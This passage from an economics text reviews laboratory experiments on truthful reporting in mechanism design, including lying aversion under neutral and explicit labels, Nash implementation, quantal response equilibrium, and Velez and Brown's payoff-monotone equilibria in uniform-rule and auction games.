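1. A beginner's partner is now certain to send X, just as a real expert would. The beginner's payoff depends only on their own type and the assignment, so it makes no difference to them whether the partner is really an expert.
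2. Against X, no message earns a beginner more than Y, because Y is what the intended equilibrium tells a beginner to send when the partner is an expert. It brings the low salary and the routine task, worth $4.
3. Sending X instead brings the high salary and half of each task, also worth $4. A beginner therefore cannot gain by switching away from X.
4. Experts were already sending their best message against X.

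Everyone sending X is therefore an equilibrium, in which everyone is treated as an expert. The same argument holds for any number of messages, because it doesn't depend on the ones that nobody sends.

In his original paper, Repullo shows that the problem arises for mechanisms that reach the target in dominant strategies, both when people know each other's preferences and when they have only beliefs about them. He concludes that, without a theory of which equilibrium people will choose, a designer should insist that all equilibria give acceptable outcomes. Secure implementation requires the same of all Nash equilibria. The employer's aim cannot meet this requirement, so Brown, Park and Velez turned to people's dislike of lying, which these proofs leave out.

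### Neutral and explicit labels

In April and May 2021, 159 subjects took part in 14 sessions at Texas A&M University. Two thirds were workers and the rest were staffers. Each period, the software formed new groups of two workers and one staffer, and made each worker a beginner or an expert with equal probability. Subjects played three practice periods and then ten more, one of which counted for payment.

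With *explicit* labels, workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". With *neutral* labels, they typed "Option A" or "Option B" for the same two choices. All subjects could see the payoffs of all three players, so they could see the consequences of each choice under either set of labels. Half of the treatments also included an option to decline to answer.

| Labels | Option to decline | Beginners: true report | Beginners: false report | Beginners: declined | Workers who chose "expert" all ten times |
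|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | no | 20.2% | 79.8% | – | 16 of 24 |
| Explicit | no | 65.2% | 34.8% | – | 4 of 24 |
| Neutral | yes | 26.5% | 68.1% | 5.4% | 17 of 30 |
| Explicit | yes | 51.1% | 40.3% | 8.6% | 4 of 28 |

In treatments without the option to decline, explicit labels more than tripled the rate of truthful reports by beginners. Experts told the truth at least 97% of the time in every treatment. The chance of drawing the expert type ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand, so nearly all the workers in the last column must have lied whenever they were beginners.

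In the neutral treatment with two reports, 60.8% of pairs played the workers' equilibrium, in which both workers report "expert". This figure seems to leave out pairs of two experts, for whom those reports are true. The individual rates imply that only 27 of the 240 reports were "beginner", so both workers reported "expert" in at least 93 of the 120 pairs, or 78%. If the 60.8% is the share of all pairs that included a beginner and played the workers' equilibrium, then at least 73% of the pairs with a beginner played it.

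The labels changed which equilibrium people played, but almost every pair was in equilibrium under both sets of labels. Either report is a best response for a beginner, so a pair of workers is in equilibrium whenever its experts tell the truth. Random reports would produce an equilibrium 56% of the time. The published rates imply that 119 of the 120 pairs were in equilibrium with neutral labels, and at least 117 of 120 with explicit ones. Both workers were truthful in only 28.3% of the neutral pairs.

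With neutral labels and two reports, staffers averaged $3.27 and the two workers together averaged $7.52, not far from the $3 and $8 expected if every worker reported "expert". Explicit labels raised the staffers' average by about $0.90 and lowered the workers' total by about $1.01.

### An option to decline

Repullo's result counts every equilibrium, including those in which people use dominated reports. But Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) showed that if people avoid such reports and each person's payoff depends only on their own private information, a designer can make any incentive-compatible rule the only equilibrium outcome of some mechanism.

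The option to decline applies this idea, using a three-message mechanism from Repullo's paper. If one worker declines, the employer assumes that this worker's type is the opposite of what the other reported. If both decline, the employer treats both as beginners. A beginner then faces these payoffs:

| Beginner's report | Partner reports "beginner" | Partner reports "expert" | Partner declines |
|---|---|---|---|
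| beginner (true) | $2 | $4 | $4 |
| expert | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| decline | $2 | $4 | $2 |

Telling the truth is now the only dominant strategy. Reporting "expert" remains a best response to a partner who reports "expert", so the workers' equilibrium still exists, as Repullo's result implies it must.

With neutral labels, adding this option reduced false reports by beginners by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 8, so the data are consistent with no effect. Workers declined only 2.7% of the time in this treatment, so a lie cost a beginner only about five cents on average, while it was worth $2 to the partner. Beginners chose the false report, which paid them slightly less on average, more than twice as often as the truth. This violates *payoff-monotone behaviour*, in which people choose reports with higher expected payoffs more often, if payoffs include only a subject's own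 money.

The option to decline did not help when labels were explicit either. Beginners told the truth less often when they could decline, partly because some did. They also made false reports slightly more often, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In a stronger test of dominance, lying would substantially lower a subject's payoff against a choice partners often make.

### What the labels changed

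Brown, Park and Velez attribute the effect of explicit labels to *lying aversion*, a reluctance to say something false even when it pays. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of ninety papers in which subjects privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and reported it for money. On average, subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

The workers' game measures something different, because a beginner gains nothing immediately by lying. Beginners weigh the discomfort of lying against the wish to help a partner or the hope that others will return the favour. Subjects saw their partners' choices after each period, and a session had at most eight workers, so everyone met some partners more than once. A sense of fairness could also favour the lie, which makes payoffs more equal when a beginner meets an expert. The beginner earns $4 either way, but the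 lie raises the expert's payoff from $2 to $4 and lowers the third player's from $5 to $3.

Labels may also have made the task clearer. A beginner can tell from "I am a beginner" which answer the employer expects, but can't tell from "Option A" what the employer wants to know. Some subjects may have given the truthful answer because it was obvious, as some did under the reversed matching rules. An experiment could separate this from lying aversion by naming the options "beginner's contract" and "expert's contract", which would explain the choice without requiring subjects to make a statement about themselves.

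A third possible reason for honesty is that a lie would harm the staffer, a player Brown, Park and Velez included for that purpose in all four treatments. Explicit labels may work mainly by drawing attention to this harm. Testing how well they work when nobody gets hurt would require a version without a staffer.

The main contrast holds up even when each session counts as a single observation. Comparing truthful reports by beginners in the seven sessions with neutral labels and the seven with explicit labels gives a p-value of 0.001. The comparison within the two-report game has only three sessions on each side, too few for such a test to reach significance at the 5% level.

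Other experiments give reason to doubt that explicit wording always has such a large effect:

- Kriss, Nagel and Weber (2013), in *Implicit vs. explicit deception in ultimatum games with incomplete information*, studied bargaining in which only the person making the offer knew how much money there was to divide. Having to state the amount led to more deception than letting the offer convey it. The effect reversed when people could add a promise to be truthful.
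- Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Truth-telling under Oath*, had subjects report a die roll to another player. Instructions that called a false message a lie reduced lying only slightly. In the 2019 version, the same wording combined with a signed oath to tell the truth cut lying by half.
- Behnk and Reuben (2021), in *On Lies and Hard Truths*, found that people were no less willing to bring about an unfair outcome when it required a lie. When the two players had social contact and the victim could judge the unfairness, people preferred to hide behind the lie.

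The beginners may have responded more strongly because giving up the lie did not directly lower their pay. Models of partial honesty describe this situation, which also arose with the harmless false votes under the median rule. Unlike those voters, beginners with explicit labels could not lie without making a false statement about themselves, yet they still lied about a third of the time. Theorists often assume that a slight aversion to lying makes people report truthfully when lying would not change their pay. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026), for example, uses this assumption to have bidders with low values report truthfully before an auction. The assumption does not apply with neutral labels, which involve no false statement, and with explicit labels it fails for a sizeable minority, who seem to care about more than their own pay and honesty.

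### When truth is an equilibrium but not dominant

Repullo's result applies when each person's information is private. If the participants all know the relevant facts but the designer does not, the designer can check their reports against one another. Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003) tested such a mechanism, adapted from one by the economist Eric Maskin, in *An experiment on Nash implementation*.

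Three players see a card that is red, yellow or green. The colour determines how each player ranks three outcomes, a, b and c. Players receive 1,500 pesetas for their favourite outcome, 1,000 for their middle choice and 500 for their worst. The designer wants a particular outcome for each colour, and it is always one player's favourite, another's middle choice and the remaining player's worst. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no mechanism can achieve this in dominant strategies.

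Each player announces a colour, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3. The rules are as follows:

1. If all three announce the same colour, they get the designer's outcome for that colour.
2. If two agree, they still get that outcome, with one exception. The odd one out can change it if they are the player who would get their favourite outcome if the majority were right.
3. If all three announce different colours, the sum of their numbers determines whose announced outcome they get.

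The exception in the second rule breaks up false agreements. Suppose the card is red but all three players announce yellow, which leads to outcome c. Player 2 can object because, if the card really were yellow, c would be their favourite outcome and they would have no reason to object. With a red card, player 2 prefers b and can get it by announcing red. In every equilibrium without randomisation, all three players therefore announce the true colour.

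Sixty subjects in Barcelona played ten rounds in changing groups. In two of the four sessions, a lone dissenter without the power to object paid a fine of 100 or 200 pesetas. Without the fine, the player who gets their worst outcome when everyone is honest would lose nothing by being the only one to lie. The fine makes telling the truth that player's only best response when the others are truthful.

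| | No fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the target outcome | 68% | 80% |
| Groups in which all three told the truth | 13% | 20% |
| True announcements | 57% | 67% |
| – by the player whose favourite is the target | 93% | 90% |
| – by the player whose middle choice is the target | 55% | 66% |
| – by the player whose worst choice is the target | 23% | 44% |

Groups reached the target outcome far more often than the equilibrium. If players announced colours at random, they would reach a truthful consensus 3.7% of the time. If they also named their favourite outcomes, they would reach the target about a third of the time. Groups can reach the target even when someone lies, because it requires only two true announcements, one from the player who likes the target best and one from either of the others. With no fine, someone had lied in 55 of the 68 cases where a group reached the target.

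The fine nearly doubled truth-telling by the player with the most reason to lie. The two sessions with fines reached the target 39 and 41 times out of 50, compared with 35 and 33 for the two without. Two sessions per treatment are too few for a convincing test. Cabrales and colleagues report a significant difference, but they treat each colour within a session as a separate observation, even though the same subjects chose for all three colours.

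The 23% rate of true announcements without a fine also needs explaining. If the player who likes the target best tells the truth, as nearly all did, the worst-off player gets 500 pesetas for certain by being honest, and never less and sometimes more by lying. Subjects cannot simply have been copying the colour on the card, because truth-telling rates differ too much between roles. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that subjects mildly dislike risk and prefer to tell the truth. In their calculations, a preference for honesty worth about 190 pesetas would make the worst-off player indifferent between the truth and the two lies. They call this explanation ad hoc because they chose the values to fit the data.

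In theory, a much weaker preference for honesty is enough if the designer can impose large fines. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) gives an example with two players who both know the facts. Player 1's report determines the outcome, and player 1 pays a fine if the two reports disagree. Player 2's report has no effect on player 2's own payoff, so even the slightest preference for honesty makes player 2 tell the truth. Player 1 expects this and tells the truth to avoid the fine.

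Player 2 is in much the same position as a beginner in the workers' game. Lying costs player 2 no money and can spare player 1 the fine if player 1 has lied too. About a third of the time, beginners told lies that helped only their partner, even when they had to type out a false statement. If player 2 might do the same, player 1 can't count on an honest report, which weakens the argument for player 1's honesty.

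## Why play misses equilibrium in small games

In the basic uniform-rule game, 29% of the Texas students' reports lost them points, and more than half of the pairs were out of equilibrium. Failures like these could have several explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of mistakes.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Some errors lose very little | Mistakes are common where they are cheap and become rarer when the stakes rise |
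| People guess wrongly what others will report | Mistakes disappear when people can see the others' reports |
| People aim at different equilibria | Every report fits some equilibrium, and groups do not miss when there is only one |
| People have too few rounds to learn | Mistakes become rarer with practice |
| People care about others' payoffs | False reports consistently help, or consistently hurt, the other players |

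### Partners' payoffs, rival equilibria and wrong guesses

Concern for the partner cannot explain the failures at peaks of 16 and 4. These peaks add up to 20, so any split leaves both students equally far from their peaks, and they earn the same. A student who wants to help the partner, or who wants equal payoffs, should therefore choose as a selfish student would. Yet only 27% of these pairs reached the target outcome. At peaks of 9 and 11, where the payoffs are also always equal, 37% of pairs did.

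Students' interests conflict at other peaks. With peaks of 5 and 17, truthful reports earn the students 20 and 18 points. The student with peak 5 can give both of them 19 by reporting 4, which gives the partner a sixteenth hour. A generous lie like this moves points between the students without reducing the total, so it should show up as an efficient split other than the target. Brown and colleagues' published rates imply that only one of 52 pairs reached such a split at these peaks, and that six did at peaks of 13 and 3. Generous lies were therefore rare, or rarely had their intended effect.

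The two students in a pair might also aim for different equilibria. With peaks of 16 and 4, one might report 13, hoping for 13 and 7 hours, while the other reports 8, hoping for 12 and 8. The reports at these peaks cannot rule this out, because each of the 21 possible reports is part of some equilibrium. With peaks of 3 and 4, however, no equilibrium includes a report above 10, yet at least 17 of 104 reports were higher than that. Pairs also missed equilibrium 19% of the time under the Groves mechanism, where there was only one equilibrium to aim for.

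Wrong guesses about the partner's report fit the data better. Students failed to best respond in 29% of reports in the basic game, but in only 14% when they moved second and knew their partner's report, and in 12.5% with live feedback. For the four pairs of peaks on opposite sides of ten, students in the basic game reduced their pair's score by 1.67 points per round more than the partner's report had made unavoidable, compared with 0.55 points for second movers.

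But the same screens also calculated the payoffs, and some students may have needed help with the arithmetic or with comparing payoffs case by case more than they needed a better guess. Wrong guesses also can't explain the mistakes that second movers still made.

### What a false report costs

The cost of a false report depends on what the partner does. Consider a student with peak 5 whose partner is equally likely to report any number from 0 to 20. Reporting 4 instead of 5 loses one point if the partner reports 16 or more, which happens in five of the 21 cases. The average loss is

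5 × 1 / 21 = 0.24 points

At 8.3 cents a point, the lie costs about two cents. Doing the same calculation for larger lies gives the following losses.

| Report with peak 5 | Average loss in points | In cents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 16 |
| 20 | 4.52 | 38 |

If the partner instead has peak 17 and reports it truthfully, reporting 4 loses one point every time, and reporting 10 loses five points. Students who expect truthful partners thus have a stronger reason to be truthful themselves.

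The size of the loss from a mistake does not explain every pattern of mistakes. The Texas pairs missed the target more often at peaks of 16 and 4 than at 9 and 11, even though equal division loses them much less at 9 and 11. Subjects under the Groves mechanism usually avoided even tiny losses. In sealed second-price auctions, however, the expected loss strongly affected bids.

### Harrison's critique and the replies

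Economists had argued about mistakes that lose subjects little money long before the uniform-rule experiment. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, subjects tend to bid more than the Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) argued that experimenters should measure these deviations by the expected payoff subjects lose rather than by the size of the bid. Harrison concluded that, on that measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium models.

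A bid can be well above equilibrium and still reduce the bidder's expected payoff only slightly. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and each bids half their value in equilibrium. A bidder with a value of $8 should bid $4, which wins 80% of the time and earns $3.20 on average. A bid of $5 always wins and earns $3. That bid is 25% too high, but the expected payoff is only 6% lower. Because payoffs are nearly flat around the best bid, bidders have little reason to find it exactly, even in a careful experiment.

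Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) replied to Harrison's *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* in a comment with the same title. One of their objections was that Harrison reported only median losses. The median bid has little chance of winning a first-price auction, so changing it rarely affects the bidder's earnings. They cited Daniel Friedman's point that Harrison's reasoning would make misbehaviour look negligible even if four or more subjects all bid at random between zero and their value.

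They also objected that expected-utility theory does not measure the absolute size of a difference in utility. An economist can count the dollars a bidder gave up, but cannot tell from the theory whether the bidder regards that amount as small. The theory predicts that people choose the best option, however little they would lose by choosing another. If the size of the loss matters, people must care about something besides the payment, such as saving effort.

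The most direct evidence came from raising the payoffs. Cox and colleagues tripled them and found no significant effect on bids. Smith and Walker later raised them as much as twentyfold and again found no significant effect, though bids moved slightly further from the risk-neutral prediction. The low cost of mistakes therefore does not explain overbidding in these auctions. Cox and colleagues suggest risk aversion instead, since risk-averse bidders would accept a smaller gain for a better chance of winning.

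They also report that subjects in one series of experiments earned $22.48 on average, when risk-neutral bidding would have earned $48.42. The higher figure seems to be what subjects would have earned if they had all changed their bids at once, so the difference overstates what one subject could have gained by bidding less while the others kept overbidding.

A large loss would not identify the cause of a mistake either, because bidders could make the same bid by misjudging their own value, choosing the wrong reply, or mispredicting their rivals. Rezende (2006) distinguishes these three causes in *Identifying the Source of Misbehavior in First-Price Auctions with Bounds on Overbidding*. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test of stakes in the Texas game, where Brown and colleagues paid all students at the same rate.

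### Quantal response equilibrium

*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds the cost of errors into the prediction. Players choose better options more often, but they do not always choose the best one. In the most common version, called logit, the probability of choosing report x is

P(x) = exp(λU(x)) / Σ exp(λU(y))

where U(x) is the expected payoff from x, and the sum covers every report y that the player could make. The number λ measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 all reports are equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always best responding.

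With λ = 1, a student with peak 5 and a random partner is about 79% as likely to report 4 as to report the truth, 5. A report of 10 is 15% as likely as the truth, and a report of 20 only 1%. The model that Brown and colleagues fitted to their feedback data has a similar formula, but its probabilities depend only on whether a report was optimal and whether it was true. A lie that loses one point is therefore as likely in this model as a lie that loses ten, so the model's good fit can't show whether students avoid errors that lose many points.

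In equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs must also be based on the probabilities with which the others actually choose each action. Consider two people who each own a house and prefer the other's. Each points to one of the houses, and they swap only if both point to the other's house. Swapping is worth one point to each, and keeping their own house is worth nothing.

If each points to the other's house with probability p, doing so earns p points on average, while pointing to one's own house earns zero. The logit formula then gives

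p = exp(λp) / (exp(λp) + 1)

For λ = 1, the solution is about 0.66. When the other owner asks to swap 66% of the time, asking to swap is worth 0.66 points, and putting that payoff into the formula gives 66% again.

| λ | Chance that each asks to swap | Chance that they swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 66% | 43% |
| 2 | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which both people always point to their own house. Neither can cause a swap alone, so neither gains by changing. But play never gets close to this equilibrium, because both people ask to swap at least half the time at every value of λ.

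### The weaker assumption behind the formula

The exact probabilities depend on the logit formula, but each owner asks to swap at least half the time whenever behaviour is payoff-monotone, meaning that reports with higher expected payoffs are more common. Asking to swap never earns less than pointing to one's own house, so it is at least as common.

Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, point out that many popular models of noisy play share a weak form of this property. If a player chooses one action more often than another, the more frequent action must have the higher expected payoff. These models include standard versions of quantal response and models in which players find it costly to control their errors. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019) notes that models that add random disturbances to payoffs restrict behaviour in further ways, which need separate evidence.

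*Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions* (Brown and Velez, 2020) tested the assumption with pairs of subjects who jointly owned an object. Both bid, and the higher bidder got the object and paid the other. The price was the winner's bid in one version and the loser's bid in another. If the object is worth 40 to one owner and 70 to the other, a Nash equilibrium can produce any price from 20 to 35 in either version.

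When behaviour is payoff-monotone, players choose bids with higher expected payoffs more often. If such play approaches equilibrium and enough bids lie outside the equilibrium range, prices should fall in roughly the lowest third of that range when the winner's bid sets the price, and in roughly the highest third when the loser's bid does. The first version should therefore favour the owner with the higher value, who buys the object, and the second should favour the seller. Brown and Velez found both biases. Bids with higher expected payoffs were generally more common, but subjects also preferred round numbers, which violates strict payoff monotonicity.

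### Equilibria that noisy play can approach

Velez and Brown use this assumption to decide which equilibria a designer should worry about. An *approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that payoff-monotone behaviour can come arbitrarily close to. In the two-house game, only the swapping equilibrium qualifies. Under payoff monotonicity, each person asks to swap at least half the time, so play cannot approach an equilibrium in which neither ever does.

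The test does not remove every equilibrium with dominated reports. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction know that the object is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second, and can bid 1, 2 or 3. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 2. In another equilibrium, the first always bids 3 and the second bids 1 or 2 with equal probability. The second bidder loses either way, but the average price falls to 1.5.

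The table shows play close to this equilibrium, with ties broken at random.

| Bid | First bidder: frequency | First bidder: expected payoff | Second bidder: frequency | Second bidder: expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.13 | 45% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.35 | 10% | −0.30 |

Each bidder earns more from the bids they make more often, as the weak form of the assumption requires. The second bidder earns slightly less by bidding 1 than by bidding 2, and the difference shrinks as the first bidder bids 3 more consistently. Noisy play can therefore approach the low-price equilibrium, and a seller who expects to receive the second-highest value has reason to worry about it.

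### Why non-bossiness protects the uniform rule

Velez and Brown prove that the difference between these games comes from bossiness. Asking people for their preferences gives the target outcome in every approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium, under every common prior, if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. A *common prior* is a shared belief about how likely each combination of preferences is. It includes the case where everyone knows everyone's preferences, as in the Texas game.

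The uniform rule, median voting and top trading cycles all qualify. None meets the stricter standard of secure implementation, which also covers equilibria that payoff-monotone play cannot approach. The second-price auction does not qualify because it is bossy.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, so its expected payoff is always at least as high as any other report's. Payoff-monotone players therefore choose it at least as often as any other report. In the two-player game, with 21 possible reports, this means each player must tell the truth at least one time in 21.

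Now suppose the peaks are 17 and 5. If the second player truthfully reports 5, the first player earns 18 points by truthfully reporting 17 and 13 by reporting 10. Against any other report, reporting 17 earns at least as much as reporting 10. Reporting 10 therefore loses at least 5/21 of a point on average, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium of this kind.

A player can lie in equilibrium only if the lie earns exactly as much as the truth against every report the partner uses. Under a non-bossy rule, equal payoffs mean equal outcomes, so replacing the lie with the truth does not change the hours. Replacing the partner's lie with the truth as well leads to the target outcome.

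The proof requires very little truth-telling, but it assumes that people respond to very small losses. If partners tell the truth only one time in 21, the loss from reporting 10 in this example could be as low as 0.24 points, or two cents. Students who ignore losses of that size could stay near the equal-division equilibrium for a long time.

The guarantee can still hold under some violations of payoff monotonicity, such as the preference for round numbers in the joint-ownership auctions. The proof requires only that every player sometimes tells the truth in equilibrium.

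### Does the theory fit the uniform-rule data?

The Texas students told the truth in 35.3% of reports, and in 22.1% at peaks of 5 and 17, where truth-telling was rarest. Both rates are well above the minimum of one in 21, or 4.8%, needed to pass the test. But the result is weak evidence for the theory, because a student who just copied the peak from the screen would also pass.

Velez and Brown also prove a stricter prediction about false reports. If one report never does worse than another and sometimes does better, players should choose the first at least as often as the second. For a student with peak 5, a report of 6 dominates 7, 7 dominates 8, and so on. Reports should therefore never become more common as they move away from the peak in either direction. A cluster of reports at 10 would contradict payoff monotonicity even if the truth were the most common report.

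The prediction about outcomes applies only when play is near equilibrium. The students' play was not, with 47% of pairs in equilibrium, so the 49% of pairs that reached the target outcome are not evidence for or against the prediction. Velez and Brown do not specify how close to equilibrium play must be. Their standard also compares each report with how partners play in general, and on that stricter test the students' play looks even further from equilibrium.

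The theory would clearly fail if nearly everyone in a population best responded but outcomes were still far from the target. The feedback format gives the closest test, with 87.5% best responses and 73.6% target outcomes. Both rates are higher than in the basic game, as the theory suggests, but most other explanations would predict that too.

### When bidders know their rivals' values

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, tested whether information about rivals affects bidding. Kim and Che note in a theoretical paper with the same title that, according to standard theory, this information should make no difference in a second-price auction, where truthful bidding is dominant.

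In the experiment, groups of bidders faced the same sets of values under two conditions, knowing only their own value in one and everyone's in the other. Velez and Brown computed the following results from the original data, which contain 300 auctions and 1,200 bids in each condition.

| | Own value known | All values known |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
| Auctions with the price at the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
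| Average price, in tokens | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Average gap between price and second-highest value | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| – in the last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| Winner's value, relative to the highest value | 98% | 95% |

The second-highest value averaged 56.5 tokens. Prices were therefore about right when bidders knew only their own value and 7.4% too high when they knew all values. The object still usually went to someone who valued it highly, so the extra information mainly moved money from the winner to the seller.

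Velez and Brown's theory explains why information matters. Suppose the values are 80, 60, 40 and 20. The bidder with value 60 who knows about the 80 can bid 75 and expect to lose, which raises the price at no cost to that bidder. Without knowing the rivals' values, the same bidder might win with that bid and have to pay more than 60. The theory guarantees the right price whenever bidders think every combination of values is possible. For a given set of actual values, it is enough if each bidder thinks the highest rival value could be either one step above or one step below their own.

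If bidders are almost certain of their rivals' values, the small remaining doubt means a harmful bid carries an expected loss, but that loss may be tiny. Velez and Brown say the guarantee might then apply only when play is very close to equilibrium.

Their theory does not explain why prices rose instead of falling, since losing bidders can bid below their values as freely as above them. In the example, suppose the bidder with value 80 bids truthfully, and each of the others is equally likely to bid truthfully or to pick a random number from 0 to 80. The average price would then be about 59, slightly below the second-highest value. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the high prices to spite, a wish to lower the winner's earnings. The two explanations fit together, since a spiteful bidder who knows all the values can do this without risk.

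When bidders knew only their own value, the gap between the price and the second-highest value had almost disappeared by the last ten rounds, but when they knew all the values, it had barely shrunk. Too little practice could explain the early errors in the first condition, but it is unlikely to explain the lasting overbidding in the second.

### How much could practice improve play?

The Texas students had little chance to learn the best report for any one situation. They faced each combination of their own peak and their partner's peak only once, because the second half of the session swapped the two peaks.

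Players still improved a little. When the two players' peaks were on opposite sides of ten, reports that ruled out an efficient split, whatever the partner did, became 6.2 percentage points less common in the second half (standard error 2.3). The average distance from the peak fell by about a third of an hour. Both estimates pool all four formats.

The players in Brown and colleagues' simulation keep the same peaks throughout and reach the target outcome 96.8% of the time in the long run. They only switch to a best response now and then, without planning ahead or looking for a dominant strategy.

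Ties help learners leave bad equilibria. When the players' peaks are 17 and 5, reports of 12 and 8 are an equilibrium. The first player has nine equally good reports, from 12 to 20, and eight of them let the second player get closer to 5. If the second player does, the first can also get closer to 17. Either player can take the first step without losing anything, so a pair of learners that keeps revising will eventually leave the equilibrium.

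The same learners often misreport their peaks. They report truthfully about 10% of the time at two of the six pairs of peaks, and about 54% of the time at the other four. With peaks of 3 and 4, for example, all eleven reports from 0 to 10 are usually equally good, so a learner has no reason to settle on the true one. This kind of learning can therefore bring groups to the target outcome without teaching anyone that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

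Other experiments suggest that people learn in roughly this way. Healy's *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* compared five public-good mechanisms in repeated play. Subjects had private information and appeared to best respond to what they had recently observed. The most efficient mechanisms were those in which such adjustments lead to an efficient equilibrium from any starting point.

In average voting, whether play reaches equilibrium can depend on the starting votes and the preferences. Suppose three people with peaks of 20, 40 and 90 vote truthfully, then repeatedly best respond to the previous round's votes. They vote 0, 10 and 100 in the second round and reach the equilibrium of 0, 20 and 100 in the third. But if all three have a peak of 50 and start by voting 0, they all vote 100 in the next round, then 0 again, and never settle. If they revised their votes one at a time, the first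 to move could bring the average as close to 50 as one vote allows, and the next could bring it to exactly 50.

How much people lose by making errors also affects learning. *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision* argues that losses from deviating give subjects a reason to learn their equilibrium strategies, and that some mechanisms amplify one person's errors more than others do. Because people have little reason to correct a mistake that rarely loses them anything, it is hard to tell whether they miss equilibrium because errors lose them little or because they learn slowly.

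Wrong guesses are also hard to separate from a poor understanding of the rule, because experimenters rarely ask subjects what they expect. A researcher could have pairs of students play the uniform rule many times with the same peaks, at two rates of pay, and ask each student to predict their partner's report before making their own. If mistakes became rarer at the higher rate, the students had been tolerating small losses. If their reports were best responses to their predictions but not to their partner's actual report, they had guessed wrongly. If their reports were poor responses even to their own predictions at both rates, they probably did not understand how the rule used their reports.
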